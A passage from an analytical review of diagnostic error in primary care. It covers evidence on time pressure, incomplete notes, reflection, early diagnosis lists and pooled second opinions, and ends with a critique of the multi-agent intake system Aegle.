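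*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) reports a second experiment, with 75 residents. The gap in diagnostic accuracy was smaller, with scores of 0.44 under time pressure and 0.53 without it. Afterwards, the residents listed any other diagnoses that had crossed their minds. Those under pressure named 0.37 plausible alternatives per case and the others 0.51, so hurried residents may settle on a diagnosis after considering fewer alternatives. They also felt more stressed, but stress didn't explain the shorter lists. The researchers could not test whether the shorter lists explained the errors, because they collected the lists only after the residents had given their diagnoses.

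Several other experiments found no effect of time pressure on accuracy. ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance*, found that complex cases lowered accuracy but time pressure did not. In an experiment by Norman and colleagues, residents told to work quickly took about 30% less time than residents told to be thorough, and both groups got about 45% of the cases right. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes another experiment, with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, in which hurrying did no measurable harm.

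ALQahtani suggests that Norman's instructions created less pressure, that his cases were too hard for extra time to help, and that experienced physicians cope better with being hurried. The last two ideas rest on splitting the first experiment's results into subgroups afterwards. Pressure had no statistically significant effect on the four hardest cases (p = 0.08) or among the more experienced residents (p = 0.65), but with so few participants, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

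None of these experiments shows how time pressure affects history-taking, because the participants had all the facts in front of them. *The influence of time pressure on adherence to guidelines* (2013) comes closer. It asked 34 Greek GPs, among other things, what history they would take in four computer-based cases of viral respiratory infection. Pulse, a British publication for GPs, reports that under time pressure they followed history-taking guidelines less closely and felt less confident, but were no more likely to misdiagnose.

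The GPs always did the cases without time pressure first, so tiredness or boredom may account for some of the decline. The unchanged accuracy also offers limited reassurance. Viral infections are so common that a GP can often recognise one after a few questions. The remaining questions mainly help detect the occasional cough with a more serious cause, and this experiment included no such case.

Time pressure also reduces what people gain from looking things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions from memory and then again after searching the literature. From memory, with no time limit, they got about a third right. Searching raised this to 65% among those under low time pressure but only to 41% among those under high pressure. Searching articles is different from questioning a patient, but a hurried person may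 stop either one before reaching the useful answer.

Interrupting the physician, as opposed to the patient, has shown no clear harm. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three experiments on this. The last one added time pressure but had only 30 participants.

### Answers that don't register

Researchers find it hardest to observe whether a physician takes in an answer. A recording shows what the patient said and a note shows what the physician wrote, but when a fact is missing from the note, the physician may have missed it or may have thought it unimportant. The GPs in the previous section who heard that gardening brought on the man's chest pain, and then explained that link away, are unusual because researchers asked them how they interpreted each answer.

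Actors posing as patients can provide indirect evidence of what visits leave out. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors, known as standardized patients, to secretly record visits with primary care clinicians in New Jersey. The clinicians had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. Before receiving any feedback, they did 46% of what guidelines called for and identified depression in 52% of the relevant visits. These figures don't separate questions that clinicians never asked from answers they failed to notice.

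Schwartz and colleagues also cite their earlier study of 400 such visits, which is more directly relevant to inattention. The actors hinted that something in the patient's life was contributing to the medical problem. Internists who overlooked the hints were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

A physician can also learn a fact and forget it before writing the note. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021), in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, point out that most GPs write the record at the end of the consultation, often after the patient has left. By then they have a diagnosis, which can alter what they remember. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Arkes and Harkness in which participants who had made a diagnosis later "recognised" symptoms that fitted it but that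 they had not seen before. Participants were also less confident about symptoms they had seen if those didn't fit the diagnosis.

### Notes compared with recordings

In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared notes with transcripts of 49 recorded visits to 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Only 31% of notes fully covered the medical issues the patient had raised, and 49% fully covered those the clinician had raised. For psychological and social issues, the figures were 45% for patient-raised issues and 92% for clinician-raised issues.

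These percentages count complete notes, so a note that left out one issue of six counts the same as a note that left out all six. They don't show that clinicians omitted most of what patients brought up. The difference between 45% and 92% is still large. Clinicians almost always recorded a social problem they had asked about, but usually left something out when the patient had raised the problems. Perhaps clinicians asked only about problems they already considered important. Some omissions may also have been sensible, for instance when an earlier note covered the issue.

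Notes also contain things that didn't happen. Weiner and colleagues found that nearly half of the notes they examined referred to information or observations that should have been in the transcript but weren't. They suspect templates, which insert ready-made text such as normal examination findings. They also cite a study of 105 secretly recorded visits by actors, in which the notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or about four omissions and two false findings per visit. Schwartz and colleagues found that, before feedback, 18% of the entries they checked were for tasks the clinician hadn't performed.

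The problem is worse in emergency departments. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine emergency residents through 180 encounters. The residents' notes recorded questions about a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive tract, but recordings showed that they had discussed 5. More than half of the notes included a blanket statement that all other systems were negative. Observers could confirm only 53% of the body systems the residents documented examining.

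Residents were less likely to document examinations they hadn't done when those examinations seemed relevant to the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of the abdomen or genitals, but 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat. But what seems relevant depends on the suspected diagnosis. A physician who is sure a patient has heartburn may consider the urinary system irrelevant and let the template fill in that section.

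For the woman with dark urine, writing "urinary: negative" is worse than leaving the entry blank, because the next reader will reasonably count it as evidence against a blocked bile duct.

### Notes written by software

Ambient scribes, which listen to the visit and use a language model to draft the note, could prevent some of these losses because they don't depend on what the physician remembers afterwards. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 Canadian family physicians with experience of scribes and watched five of the physicians at work. Fourteen said that the scribes left out unspoken information, such as gestures. If the woman says "it hurts here" and points below her right ribs, the draft will lack the location unless the physician says it aloud.

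All 17 said they had to correct transcription errors, and ten mentioned unwanted material in the notes, such as casual remarks about family members. Five found it harder to recall the patient afterwards, which matters because the physician has to notice what is missing from the draft. Most also saw benefits. Ten said they could listen more actively, and two said they noticed more of the patient's nonverbal cues.

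These are physicians' impressions from late 2024, and the researchers did not measure how often the software omitted anything. Current products may do better. But even a perfect transcript contains only what people said, so it can't make up for a question the physician didn't ask.

### A record that fits the diagnosis

Omissions are more harmful when they all favour the same conclusion. Kostopoulou and colleagues looked for this pattern in the notes of 34 British GPs, who each saw 12 standardized patients played by actors. Each actor answered the GP's questions from a script of 34 to 56 facts that together allowed only one correct diagnosis. The GPs saw six patients using their usual electronic record. On another day, they saw the other six using a version that suggested possible diagnoses at the start and made symptoms easier to enter.

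Five other GPs then judged which facts a physician might reasonably ask about for each diagnosis the participants had given. A fact counted as related to a diagnosis if at least three of the five agreed. The researchers used the diagnosis each participant had made, whether right or wrong.

| Average per consultation | Usual record | With decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Items recorded | 12.15 | 15.73 |
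| Items related to the GP's own diagnosis | 8.40 | 9.60 |
| Other items (by subtraction) | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Mean share related to the diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Items entered as standard codes | 2.15 | 12.39 |
| Items entered as free text | 10.00 | 3.34 |

With the usual record, the GPs wrote down about 12 items, roughly a third of the shortest script and less than a quarter of the longest. On average, 71% of these items related to the diagnosis they had chosen. With decision support, they recorded 3.6 more items, and about two-thirds of the increase was in items unrelated to their diagnosis.

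Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that cognitive bias led the GPs to record selectively. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The researchers compared the notes with the scripts, not with recordings of what the GPs asked, so the GPs may have asked one-sided questions and written down everything they heard. A share of 0.71 is also hard to interpret alone, because even an unbiased GP would choose a diagnosis that fits most of the findings. The fall to 0.63 is more informative, but the software may have caused it either by making the GPs consider more diseases or by saving them typing. The GPs also always used the software second, so practice could explain some of the change.

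Whatever the cause, selective omissions mislead the next reader, even when every entry in the note is accurate. Suppose a patient reports ten independent facts. Six favour reflux over gallstones with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, and four favour gallstones over reflux just as strongly. Together they favour reflux by 2⁶ / 2⁴ = 4 to 1. If the physician records all six facts that favour reflux but only one that favours gallstones, the note favours reflux by 2⁶ / 2¹ = 32 to 1. A colleague who reads the note will think reflux is nearly certain and cannot tell from it that three facts are missing.

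Some physicians would consider such a note better because it is shorter and lets a colleague see at once what the first physician thought and why. Symptoms that turned out to be irrelevant can distract the reader, and researchers who later analyse the records may find false links between those symptoms and the disease. Kostopoulou and colleagues reply that this assumes the diagnosis is right. If it is wrong, or if treatment fails, the next clinician needs the findings that didn't fit. They add that selective records can mislead researchers too. If GPs mostly record a symptom when they already suspect the disease it is known for, the symptom will look like a stronger sign of that disease than it is.

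The reply is convincing about what a note should contain, but it doesn't justify long notes in general. The notes in Berdahl's study covered 14 body systems, which made them less trustworthy. A physician can write a short note that gives the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the two or three findings that count against it, such as "Antacids don't help; urine dark twice."

### How many diagnoses physicians miss

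In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) had pairs of GPs review the records of 2,057 randomly chosen consultations at 21 English practices. The GPs looked for missed diagnostic opportunities, meaning cases where the available evidence would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. They agreed on 89, or 4.3% of consultations. Among consultations that involved a new diagnosis, the rate was 7.4%. The reviewers judged that 37% of the missed opportunities had caused moderate or severe harm.

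In 61 of the 89 cases (68%), something went wrong in the encounter between patient and clinician. That category includes the history, the examination and the choice of tests, so problems with history-taking alone account for at most 68% of cases. Most cases had more than one cause, and in 48% the practice failed to follow up or keep track of information.

Diagnostic errors affect about 5% of US adults in outpatient care each year, or some 12 million people, according to a widely cited estimate. This is close to the English figure partly by coincidence, because the US figure is a share of adults per year and the English figure is a share of consultations.

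The size and certainty of the English figure depend on the reviewers' judgement. Working separately, they flagged 207 consultations between them but agreed on only 35. After discussing the cases, they agreed on 89, and rated only 32 of those as likely or certain. Hindsight may also have influenced their judgements.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The reviewers excluded patients who left the practice or died within nine months of the consultation, some of whom may have suffered the worst errors. They also had to rely on the notes. Suppose the woman returns after four months with an obvious gallstone attack, and a reviewer goes back to the first visit. The note mentions burning pain, coffee and earlier heartburn, but not her urine or her shoulder blade, so the reviewer may well decide that the physician could not have known. The reviewer could still record a "possible"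 missed opportunity, a category that required little or no written evidence, but would have to guess what the patient might have said. When a physician asks less and writes less down, it is harder to show later that the diagnosis could have been made.

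## What reflection, early prompts and second opinions do for clinicians

The note doesn't show which questions the physician failed to ask, so the best time to correct an early impression is while the patient is still in the room. The physician can see a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A colleague's opinion usually comes after the history is complete, when it can change how the physician interprets the facts but seldom adds any. None of the remedies in this section requires a team of AI agents, and some cost very little. A study of whether such a team is worth having should compare it with these remedies as well as with a physician working alone.

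### Teaching physicians about bias

The most direct approach is to teach physicians about anchoring and confirmation bias, hoping they will notice these biases in their own thinking. This takes no time during the visit. But *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports that such courses have largely failed to improve physicians' diagnoses, though they have made physicians more aware of biases.

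Similar training works a little better in education generally. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues combined randomized trials and found that it reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. Physicians may have a harder task than students taking a test on biases, because a physician who has anchored on reflux finds that diagnosis obvious and doesn't feel biased.

Mamede and colleagues tried teaching physicians about diseases instead. They recruited 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Some residents spent two hours comparing written cases of diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea, and others did the same for jaundice. Both groups listed the findings that separate one disease from another, then checked their lists against experts' lists. A week later, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, followed by new cases that resembled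 that disease but had other causes. A recently seen disease comes to mind too easily, an effect called availability bias.

On these misleading cases, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and the others scored 0.24. On cases that the earlier reading hadn't made misleading, those who had studied the diseases scored 0.36 and the others 0.41, a difference that wasn't reliable. This is a little odd, because extra knowledge ought to help with both kinds of case, but the samples were small. The larger difficulty is practical, because two hours of work protected residents against confusion within one group of diseases, and a family physician would need to repeat it for many others.

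### Structured reflection and checklists

In structured reflection, the physician stops and re-examines a particular case. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the version that Mamede's group developed. The physician first gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that would be expected if it were right but are absent. The physician then names alternative diagnoses and makes the same three lists for each.

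For the woman whose appointment entry read "heartburn?", the physician would write that burning pain supports reflux and that the failure of antacids counts against it. Under gallstones, the physician might write that a blocked bile duct should darken the urine, and realise that nobody had asked her about its colour.

Reviews of the research on guided reflection are fairly favourable. In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) found that guided reflection and cognitive forcing were the two strategies that consistently helped. Cognitive forcing makes physicians carry out a set check, such as naming an alternative diagnosis, before they settle on one. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies, estimated that guided reflection improves performance by 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow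 a bell curve, the average physician who reflects would do better than about 65% of those who don't.

Individual trials have been less consistent. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked 186 students to do a short or long version of the exercise or to give only their first impressions. Neither version improved accuracy. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which reflection helped residents with complex cases but made students less accurate. Reflection may be useful only to people who know a good deal about the competing diseases, which would fit Norman's view that errors come mostly from missing knowledge. However, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports that students who reflected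 diagnosed skin conditions more accurately. Their confidence hardly changed, so it was no better a guide to whether they were right.

Shorter tools improve diagnostic accuracy less. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled experiments on checklists and other workplace aids for physicians, and found that they improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomized trial, tested a prompt called SLOW, which tells doctors to slow down and think about the case. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the prompt made no difference to accuracy.

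In nearly all these experiments the participants read a finished case, so reflection could correct the weight they gave to a fact but could not reveal a missing one. In a clinic it might do both, as with the dark urine, but only if the physician reflects before the patient leaves. Lambe and colleagues note that the full procedure takes significant time. A GP with 13 minutes for the whole visit could use it for a few puzzling patients a week, but would have to identify those patients first.

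Martínez and Martínez argue that the remedy should depend on the bias. They suggest that a short delay or a second starting hypothesis may be enough to counter anchoring, while confirmation bias calls for more effort, such as looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The idea is reasonable but would be hard to follow in practice, because physicians and researchers can rarely tell which bias is at work in a given case.

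### A list of diagnoses before the first question

Physicians ask about the diseases they have thought of, so an early list of possible diagnoses could lead them to ask questions they would otherwise have skipped. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* with 297 GPs in England, 30 of them trainees.

Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients over the internet, three each with chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. Every case had one correct diagnosis and a more common disease that explained some of the symptoms. For example, one patient with abdominal pain had ovarian cancer, which could have been mistaken for irritable bowel syndrome. The GPs first read the patient's age, sex, risk factors, medicines, past illnesses and reason for coming. They could then request any history, examination or test, and a researcher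 on the telephone put the answer on their screen.

The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to three groups. The first group had no help. The second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. DXplain, a diagnostic program that predates language models, had generated each list from the opening information alone, and two GPs had checked it. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses, appeared in random order and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The third group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the same list, minus any diseases their questions had ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

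| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds of a correct diagnosis compared with no list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% | – |
| List before any questions | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| List after a first diagnosis | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients (confidence interval 9 to 146). Its effect did not vary detectably with the difficulty of the case or the GP's experience. Only the early list differed reliably from no help, but this does not quite prove that early is better than late, because the interval for the late list includes benefits as large as the early list's apparent benefit.

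The cases also favored the list, because the correct diagnosis was always on it and was always less common than its main competitor. Anything that turned GPs away from the obvious answer would therefore have tended to raise their scores. Most people with a stomach ache don't have ovarian cancer, and listing it every time could lead to needless scans for some of them. The experiment could not measure that harm because it included no case in which the common disease was the right answer.

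A later study, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), tested the early list in conditions closer to a real visit. The researchers built the list into the GPs' record software and measured accuracy in the consultations with actors described in the previous section. Accuracy was 58.3% with the list and 49.5% without it. The average visit lasted 14.4 minutes instead of 13.7, and GPs ordered 2.8 tests instead of 2.5, but neither difference was statistically significant. The GPs needed 20 to 40 minutes to learn the system. They always used it in their second session, so practice might have contributed to the gain in accuracy, although accuracy did not rise measurably within either session.

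These gains of six to nine percentage points compare well with those from older diagnostic programs, which required physicians to collect the facts first and enter them afterwards. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a study of two such programs, in which 144 internists listed the correct diagnosis for 46.4% of difficult cases without help and 50.8% with it. They also cite a trial in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at a program's advice only about 2% of the time. Physicians who are sure of a diagnosis see no reason to ask for advice, so a list that appears automatically has an advantage regardless of its contents.

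### What the early list changed

Kostopoulou and colleagues detected no difference between the three groups in how many items of information GPs requested or how long they took. At first sight, this conflicts with the theory that the list works by widening the search, because GPs who see it should then request more information.

They needn't, though, because the researchers compared how much the GPs searched, not what they searched for. GPs in the trial asked about 19 questions per case. A GP who drops "Does coffee make it worse?" and adds "Has your urine changed colour?" still asks 19 but learns much more. The questions may also have stayed the same, with the answers meaning more to a GP who already had the right disease in mind. Or the list may have helped only at the end, when a GP trying to name the disease remembered seeing it there. Only a change in the questions would put extra facts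 in the record. Otherwise, the GP gets more diagnoses right but the next physician inherits the same gaps.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments in which family physicians read a short description of a patient, gave a first diagnosis, rated their certainty and then, in some cases, saw a list of diagnostic suggestions. In the first experiment, with 194 physicians, the list did not reliably reduce certainty or make physicians more likely to change their diagnosis.

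In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven further facts, all chosen to favour no diagnosis. They requested 4.4 with the list and 4.2 without it, again not a reliable difference. But they rated the neutral facts as more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had the list. Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that physicians had looked for their own diagnosis on the list and felt reassured when they found it. So in the third experiment they removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Physicians then changed their minds in 18.9% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the list included that diagnosis and 18.0% when there was no list. Removing the diagnosis therefore avoided the list's harm, but the shortened list had no benefit over having no list.

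These results may apply more to late lists than early ones. Unlike the early group in the 2014 trial, the physicians had to write down a diagnosis before they saw any suggestions. Kourtidis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the physicians reluctant to change their minds. They also point out that with only seven facts available, there was little room to pursue another hypothesis. The actors could answer far more questions. The fuller notes from those consultations may be a sign that an early list changes what GPs ask, but easier data entry could also explain them.

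In all three experiments, physicians who were more confident in the first diagnosis were less likely to change their minds. In the two experiments that measured these outcomes, they also requested fewer facts and rated them as more supportive of that diagnosis.

### Why a second opinion should be independent

A physician can also ask a colleague. In *Informal Peer Diagnostic Second Opinion*, a 2025 survey of 338 clinicians at US teaching hospitals, 97% thought this improved accuracy and safety. About half said they did it always or most of the time when they were uncertain, and lack of time was one of the main barriers. Asking when uncertain offers little protection against anchoring, because an anchored physician is often not uncertain.

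A second opinion adds more when the two physicians make different mistakes. Suppose three physicians answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has gallstones, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err on the same patients, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one physician alone.

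| Each physician is right | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 40% |

The last row shows that a vote makes things worse when most physicians get the question wrong. Real cases fall between the two columns, since physicians learn from similar textbooks and the same misleading symptom fools many of them. (AI agents that run on one model have even more in common.)

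A group that chooses its most common diagnosis can be right even when most of its physicians are wrong, because their wrong answers may differ. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. For example, if four of nine physicians correctly say gallstones and the other five each name a different disease, the group chooses gallstones, but it would choose reflux if all five said reflux.

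Telling a second physician what the first one thinks can easily undermine the independence of the second opinion. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomized trial with a patient simulator, 20 of 21 physicians reached the correct diagnosis when nobody had suggested one. Of the 23 who were first given a wrong diagnosis, 15 got it right and six adopted the wrong one. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was already clear, and trials that stop for this reason tend to exaggerate effects. Even so, a referral letter that names a diagnosis, such as reflux, probably makes a fresh opinion less likely.

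### Pooling physicians' diagnoses

Pooling means collecting diagnoses from people who have not consulted each other and combining them by a fixed rule. The largest early test, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), a website where physicians and students write and solve teaching cases. Each solver submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. A first choice counted as one point, a second as half a point and a third as a third of a point, and the diagnoses with the most points formed the group's list.

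Individuals had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases, compared with 85.6% for groups of nine. Much of the gain came from adding one person, as groups of two did 12.5 points better than individuals. Groups of nine physicians from other specialties also did better than individual specialists working on cases in their own field (85.5% versus 66.3%). Counting any of the top three diagnoses is generous, because a physician can treat only one leading diagnosis at a time. When only the group's first choice counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time. Under the strictest scoring, which also limited individuals to one diagnosis, groups of nine were still ahead by 19.7 points.

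The case material is a more serious limitation. Whoever writes a Human Dx case knows the answer and selects the findings. An expert panel then reviews each case, and the site may remove those that many users find unclear, according to *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, a later study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues automated the pooling. A patient in a clinic supplies facts in no particular order and leaves some out. Nearly 80% of Barnett's solvers were trainees or students, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases may not resemble those in practice. The same reservations apply to later research that uses the site's cases to pool physicians with AI, such as *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*.

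For intake, the main problem is that every solver reads the same text. If the author leaves out the dark urine, none of the nine solvers sees it, and their errors are no longer independent. Another study by Kurvers and his colleagues, *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by reanalysing the two British experiments on early lists, in which each GP had questioned the patient separately. A computer drew groups of three to nine GPs and took each group's most common diagnosis.

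On average, pooled GPs did better than individual GPs, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. In the nine online cases, three unaided GPs pooled together did about as well as one GP with an early list, and larger groups did better than that one GP. With the actors, one GP with the list did better than even nine unaided GPs pooled together. Pooling GPs who had each used the early list gave the best results in both sets.

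Pooling improved accuracy on average but lowered it in one of the nine cases in the online experiment and in five of the 12 cases with the actors. Unaided GPs were right only 48% of the time with the actors, and the five cases were generally the harder ones. Giving the decision to the most experienced GP in the group was worse than picking a GP at random. Following the most confident GP helped slightly online but not with the actors.

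Sending a patient to three GPs would take three appointments. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the first GP could instead send a description of the case to two others. That would save time but lose the unusual feature of their data, which is that each GP asked their own questions. The other two GPs would be working from the first GP's questions and note, much like the readers of a Human Dx case.

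Khoong, Fontil and colleagues (2021) tried that arrangement with real outpatients in *Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence*. They studied 509 visits to 28 primary care clinicians in which the diagnosis might be uncertain. Study physicians summarized each visit from the finished note and posted the summary on Human Dx, where at least five other physicians gave opinions. The clinician saw the pooled opinions for a random half of the visits.

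The second opinion arrived a median of 12 days after the visit. Clinicians felt moderately or very confident of the diagnosis in 54% of the cases where they saw it and 46% of those where they did not, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They said it changed their plan in 18% of cases. Khoong and colleagues did not measure whether the diagnoses were correct. Greater confidence is good if the physician is right, but in the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues it was associated with asking fewer questions.

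### Discussion and the first speaker

Multidisciplinary teams normally talk before they decide, which has advantages over only voting. Members can share facts that the others lack. A surgeon who would be outvoted eight to one may be the only member who has seen the disease before, and can explain in the discussion why the others are wrong.

Groups tend to spend their time on facts everyone already knows, so they often miss the best option when it depends on something only one member knows. If only a junior doctor has heard about a patient's dark urine, the meeting may end before anyone else hears about it.

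Unlike pooling, discussion also lets the first speaker influence the others. Nine independent physicians who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. If the senior consultant speaks first and the other eight go along, the meeting is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is. The simulator trial makes this plausible, since about a quarter of the physicians in it adopted a wrong diagnosis that someone had suggested to them. But those physicians received the suggestion individually, and in a meeting a colleague might object to it.

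The evidence from actual meetings doesn't settle whether working in a group improves clinicians' decisions. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* mainly examines how decisions in cancer team meetings get worse as a long meeting goes on. It cites research in which members' critical thinking, including their willingness to examine the drawbacks of each option, was the best predictor of good group decisions. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was little evidence on how much team-based diagnosis improves accuracy, despite its good reputation. In 2026 Martínez and Martínez were still proposing experiments to test whether working in a group weakens physicians' biases or amplifies them.

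A team can keep some of the benefits of both methods by having members write down their diagnoses before anyone speaks. The nominal group technique, which medicine has used for decades, begins this way. Writing the diagnoses down takes a minute or two and shows the chair at once who disagrees. The consultant can still persuade everyone afterwards, but the surgeon's different answer is already on paper, so somebody can ask about it.

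## How a multi-agent intake system works: the case of Aegle

In Aegle, Chen and colleagues' system for the first outpatient visit, each specialist agent writes down its proposals before it can see the other agents' proposals. All the agents run on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which dates from late 2025.

### One turn of the conversation

Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a girl aged three years and five months who has a heart murmur. The simulated patient is a language model that plays her mother and answers questions from a written case. The mother says that a check-up revealed the murmur about two years ago, that her daughter recently had a follow-up echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and that the doctor advised further evaluation.

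An agent called the orchestrator reads the conversation and the record so far and decides which specialists to involve. Here it picks cardiology and paediatrics and tells them to collect a complete history. If it needs only a simple detail, it can skip the specialists and suggest a question on its own.

The two specialist agents work at the same time, and neither can see what the other is writing. One asks what the echocardiogram showed, while the other asks for the girl's height and weight and whether she is growing normally. Both also propose changes to the record, which in this case are nearly the same.

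Another agent, the aggregator, combines the proposals and updates the record. It then writes the mother a reply that includes both questions. Her answer starts the next turn.

The record at any moment is the system's state:

S = [F, P]

F contains the facts, in five fields: basic information, the present illness, past medical history, physical examination and test results. P contains the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the treatment plan. F therefore covers the Subjective and Objective parts of a SOAP note, and P covers the Assessment and Plan. If t is the number of the turn, the aggregator's two steps are:

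S(t+1) = write(S(t), the specialists' proposed changes)

reply(t+1) = speak(S(t+1))

In the first equation, the new record depends on the old record and the proposals. As written, the second equation makes the reply depend only on the new record, but the aggregator is also instructed to pass on the specialists' suggested questions, which have no field in the record.

After the mother's first message, the aggregator fills in the basic information and the present illness. The other three fields of F are blank, and so is P.

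### Why the facts come before the diagnosis

P stays blank while the agents take the history. They keep asking questions until every required field of F has an entry or the patient has said the information isn't available. The system then freezes F so that no agent can change it. The specialists separately propose diagnoses and treatments from the same facts, and the aggregator merges their proposals into P.

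Freezing F prevents agents from changing the facts to fit a diagnosis. An agent that has settled on reflux can't delete the record that antacids failed, whereas a physician who writes the note after reaching a diagnosis may leave out facts that don't fit it. A reader can also check each conclusion against facts recorded before any agent wrote a diagnosis.

Even when P is blank, the system's replies can suggest a conclusion to the patient or parent. In the murmur case, the first reply begins by reassuring the mother that most murmurs in children are "physiological", meaning harmless. This is sensible as a general remark, but the system doesn't yet have the scan results, and a doctor has asked for further evaluation. The reassurance doesn't appear in the record, and it might lead the mother to play down her daughter's symptoms.

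Freezing F also prevents the system from following up ideas that arise during diagnosis. Suppose the woman with stomach pain has answered enough questions to fill every field, and a gastroenterology agent then thinks of a blocked bile duct. The colour of her urine would help, but the agent can no longer ask about it. Aegle goes only once through the diagnostic loop that the National Academies describe. Its completeness test doesn't solve the problem, because the present-illness field can be full without any mention of urine. Letting agents add facts at this stage, but not remove any, would keep most of the protection that freezing F provides.

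### Which error each part could prevent

Chen and colleagues present independent specialists as the remedy for anchoring, and separating F from P as the remedy for committing to a diagnosis too early. Other parts of the design also correspond to errors physicians make.

| Part of Aegle | Error it could prevent | How the error could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Several specialists | Asking only about the most prominent symptom | The orchestrator picks only specialists who fit the first complaint |
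| Separate work in each turn | Going along with whoever speaks first | The agents share one model and read a record that others shaped in earlier turns |
| Required fields in F | Ending the history too soon | A field can be full but lack the decisive fact |
| Updating the record before replying | Forgetting an answer before writing the note | The aggregator can leave out or misstate the answer |
| Freezing F before diagnosis | Tailoring the facts to the diagnosis | An unwritten early diagnosis can still influence the questions |

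An early impression is most likely to do harm when the orchestrator chooses which specialists to call. If a patient opens with "heartburn", the orchestrator may call only a gastroenterologist. If the problem is actually the heart, no cardiologist will ask whether the pain comes on with exertion. The orchestrator chooses again at every turn, so it could add a cardiologist later, but only if a question prompts the patient to mention the relevant fact.

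Chen and colleagues illustrate anchoring with a patient who has severe chest pain, occasional acid reflux and mild backache. In their drawing, which does not show a test result, a single model identifies only a possible heart problem, while in Aegle three specialists take one symptom each. Dividing the symptoms could be harmful, because severe chest pain and back pain together can indicate a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The actual system reduces this risk by giving every specialist the whole record.

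### Whether good questions need hypotheses

If Aegle's specialist agents really took the history without considering any diagnoses, they, like physicians, would have little basis for choosing which questions to ask.

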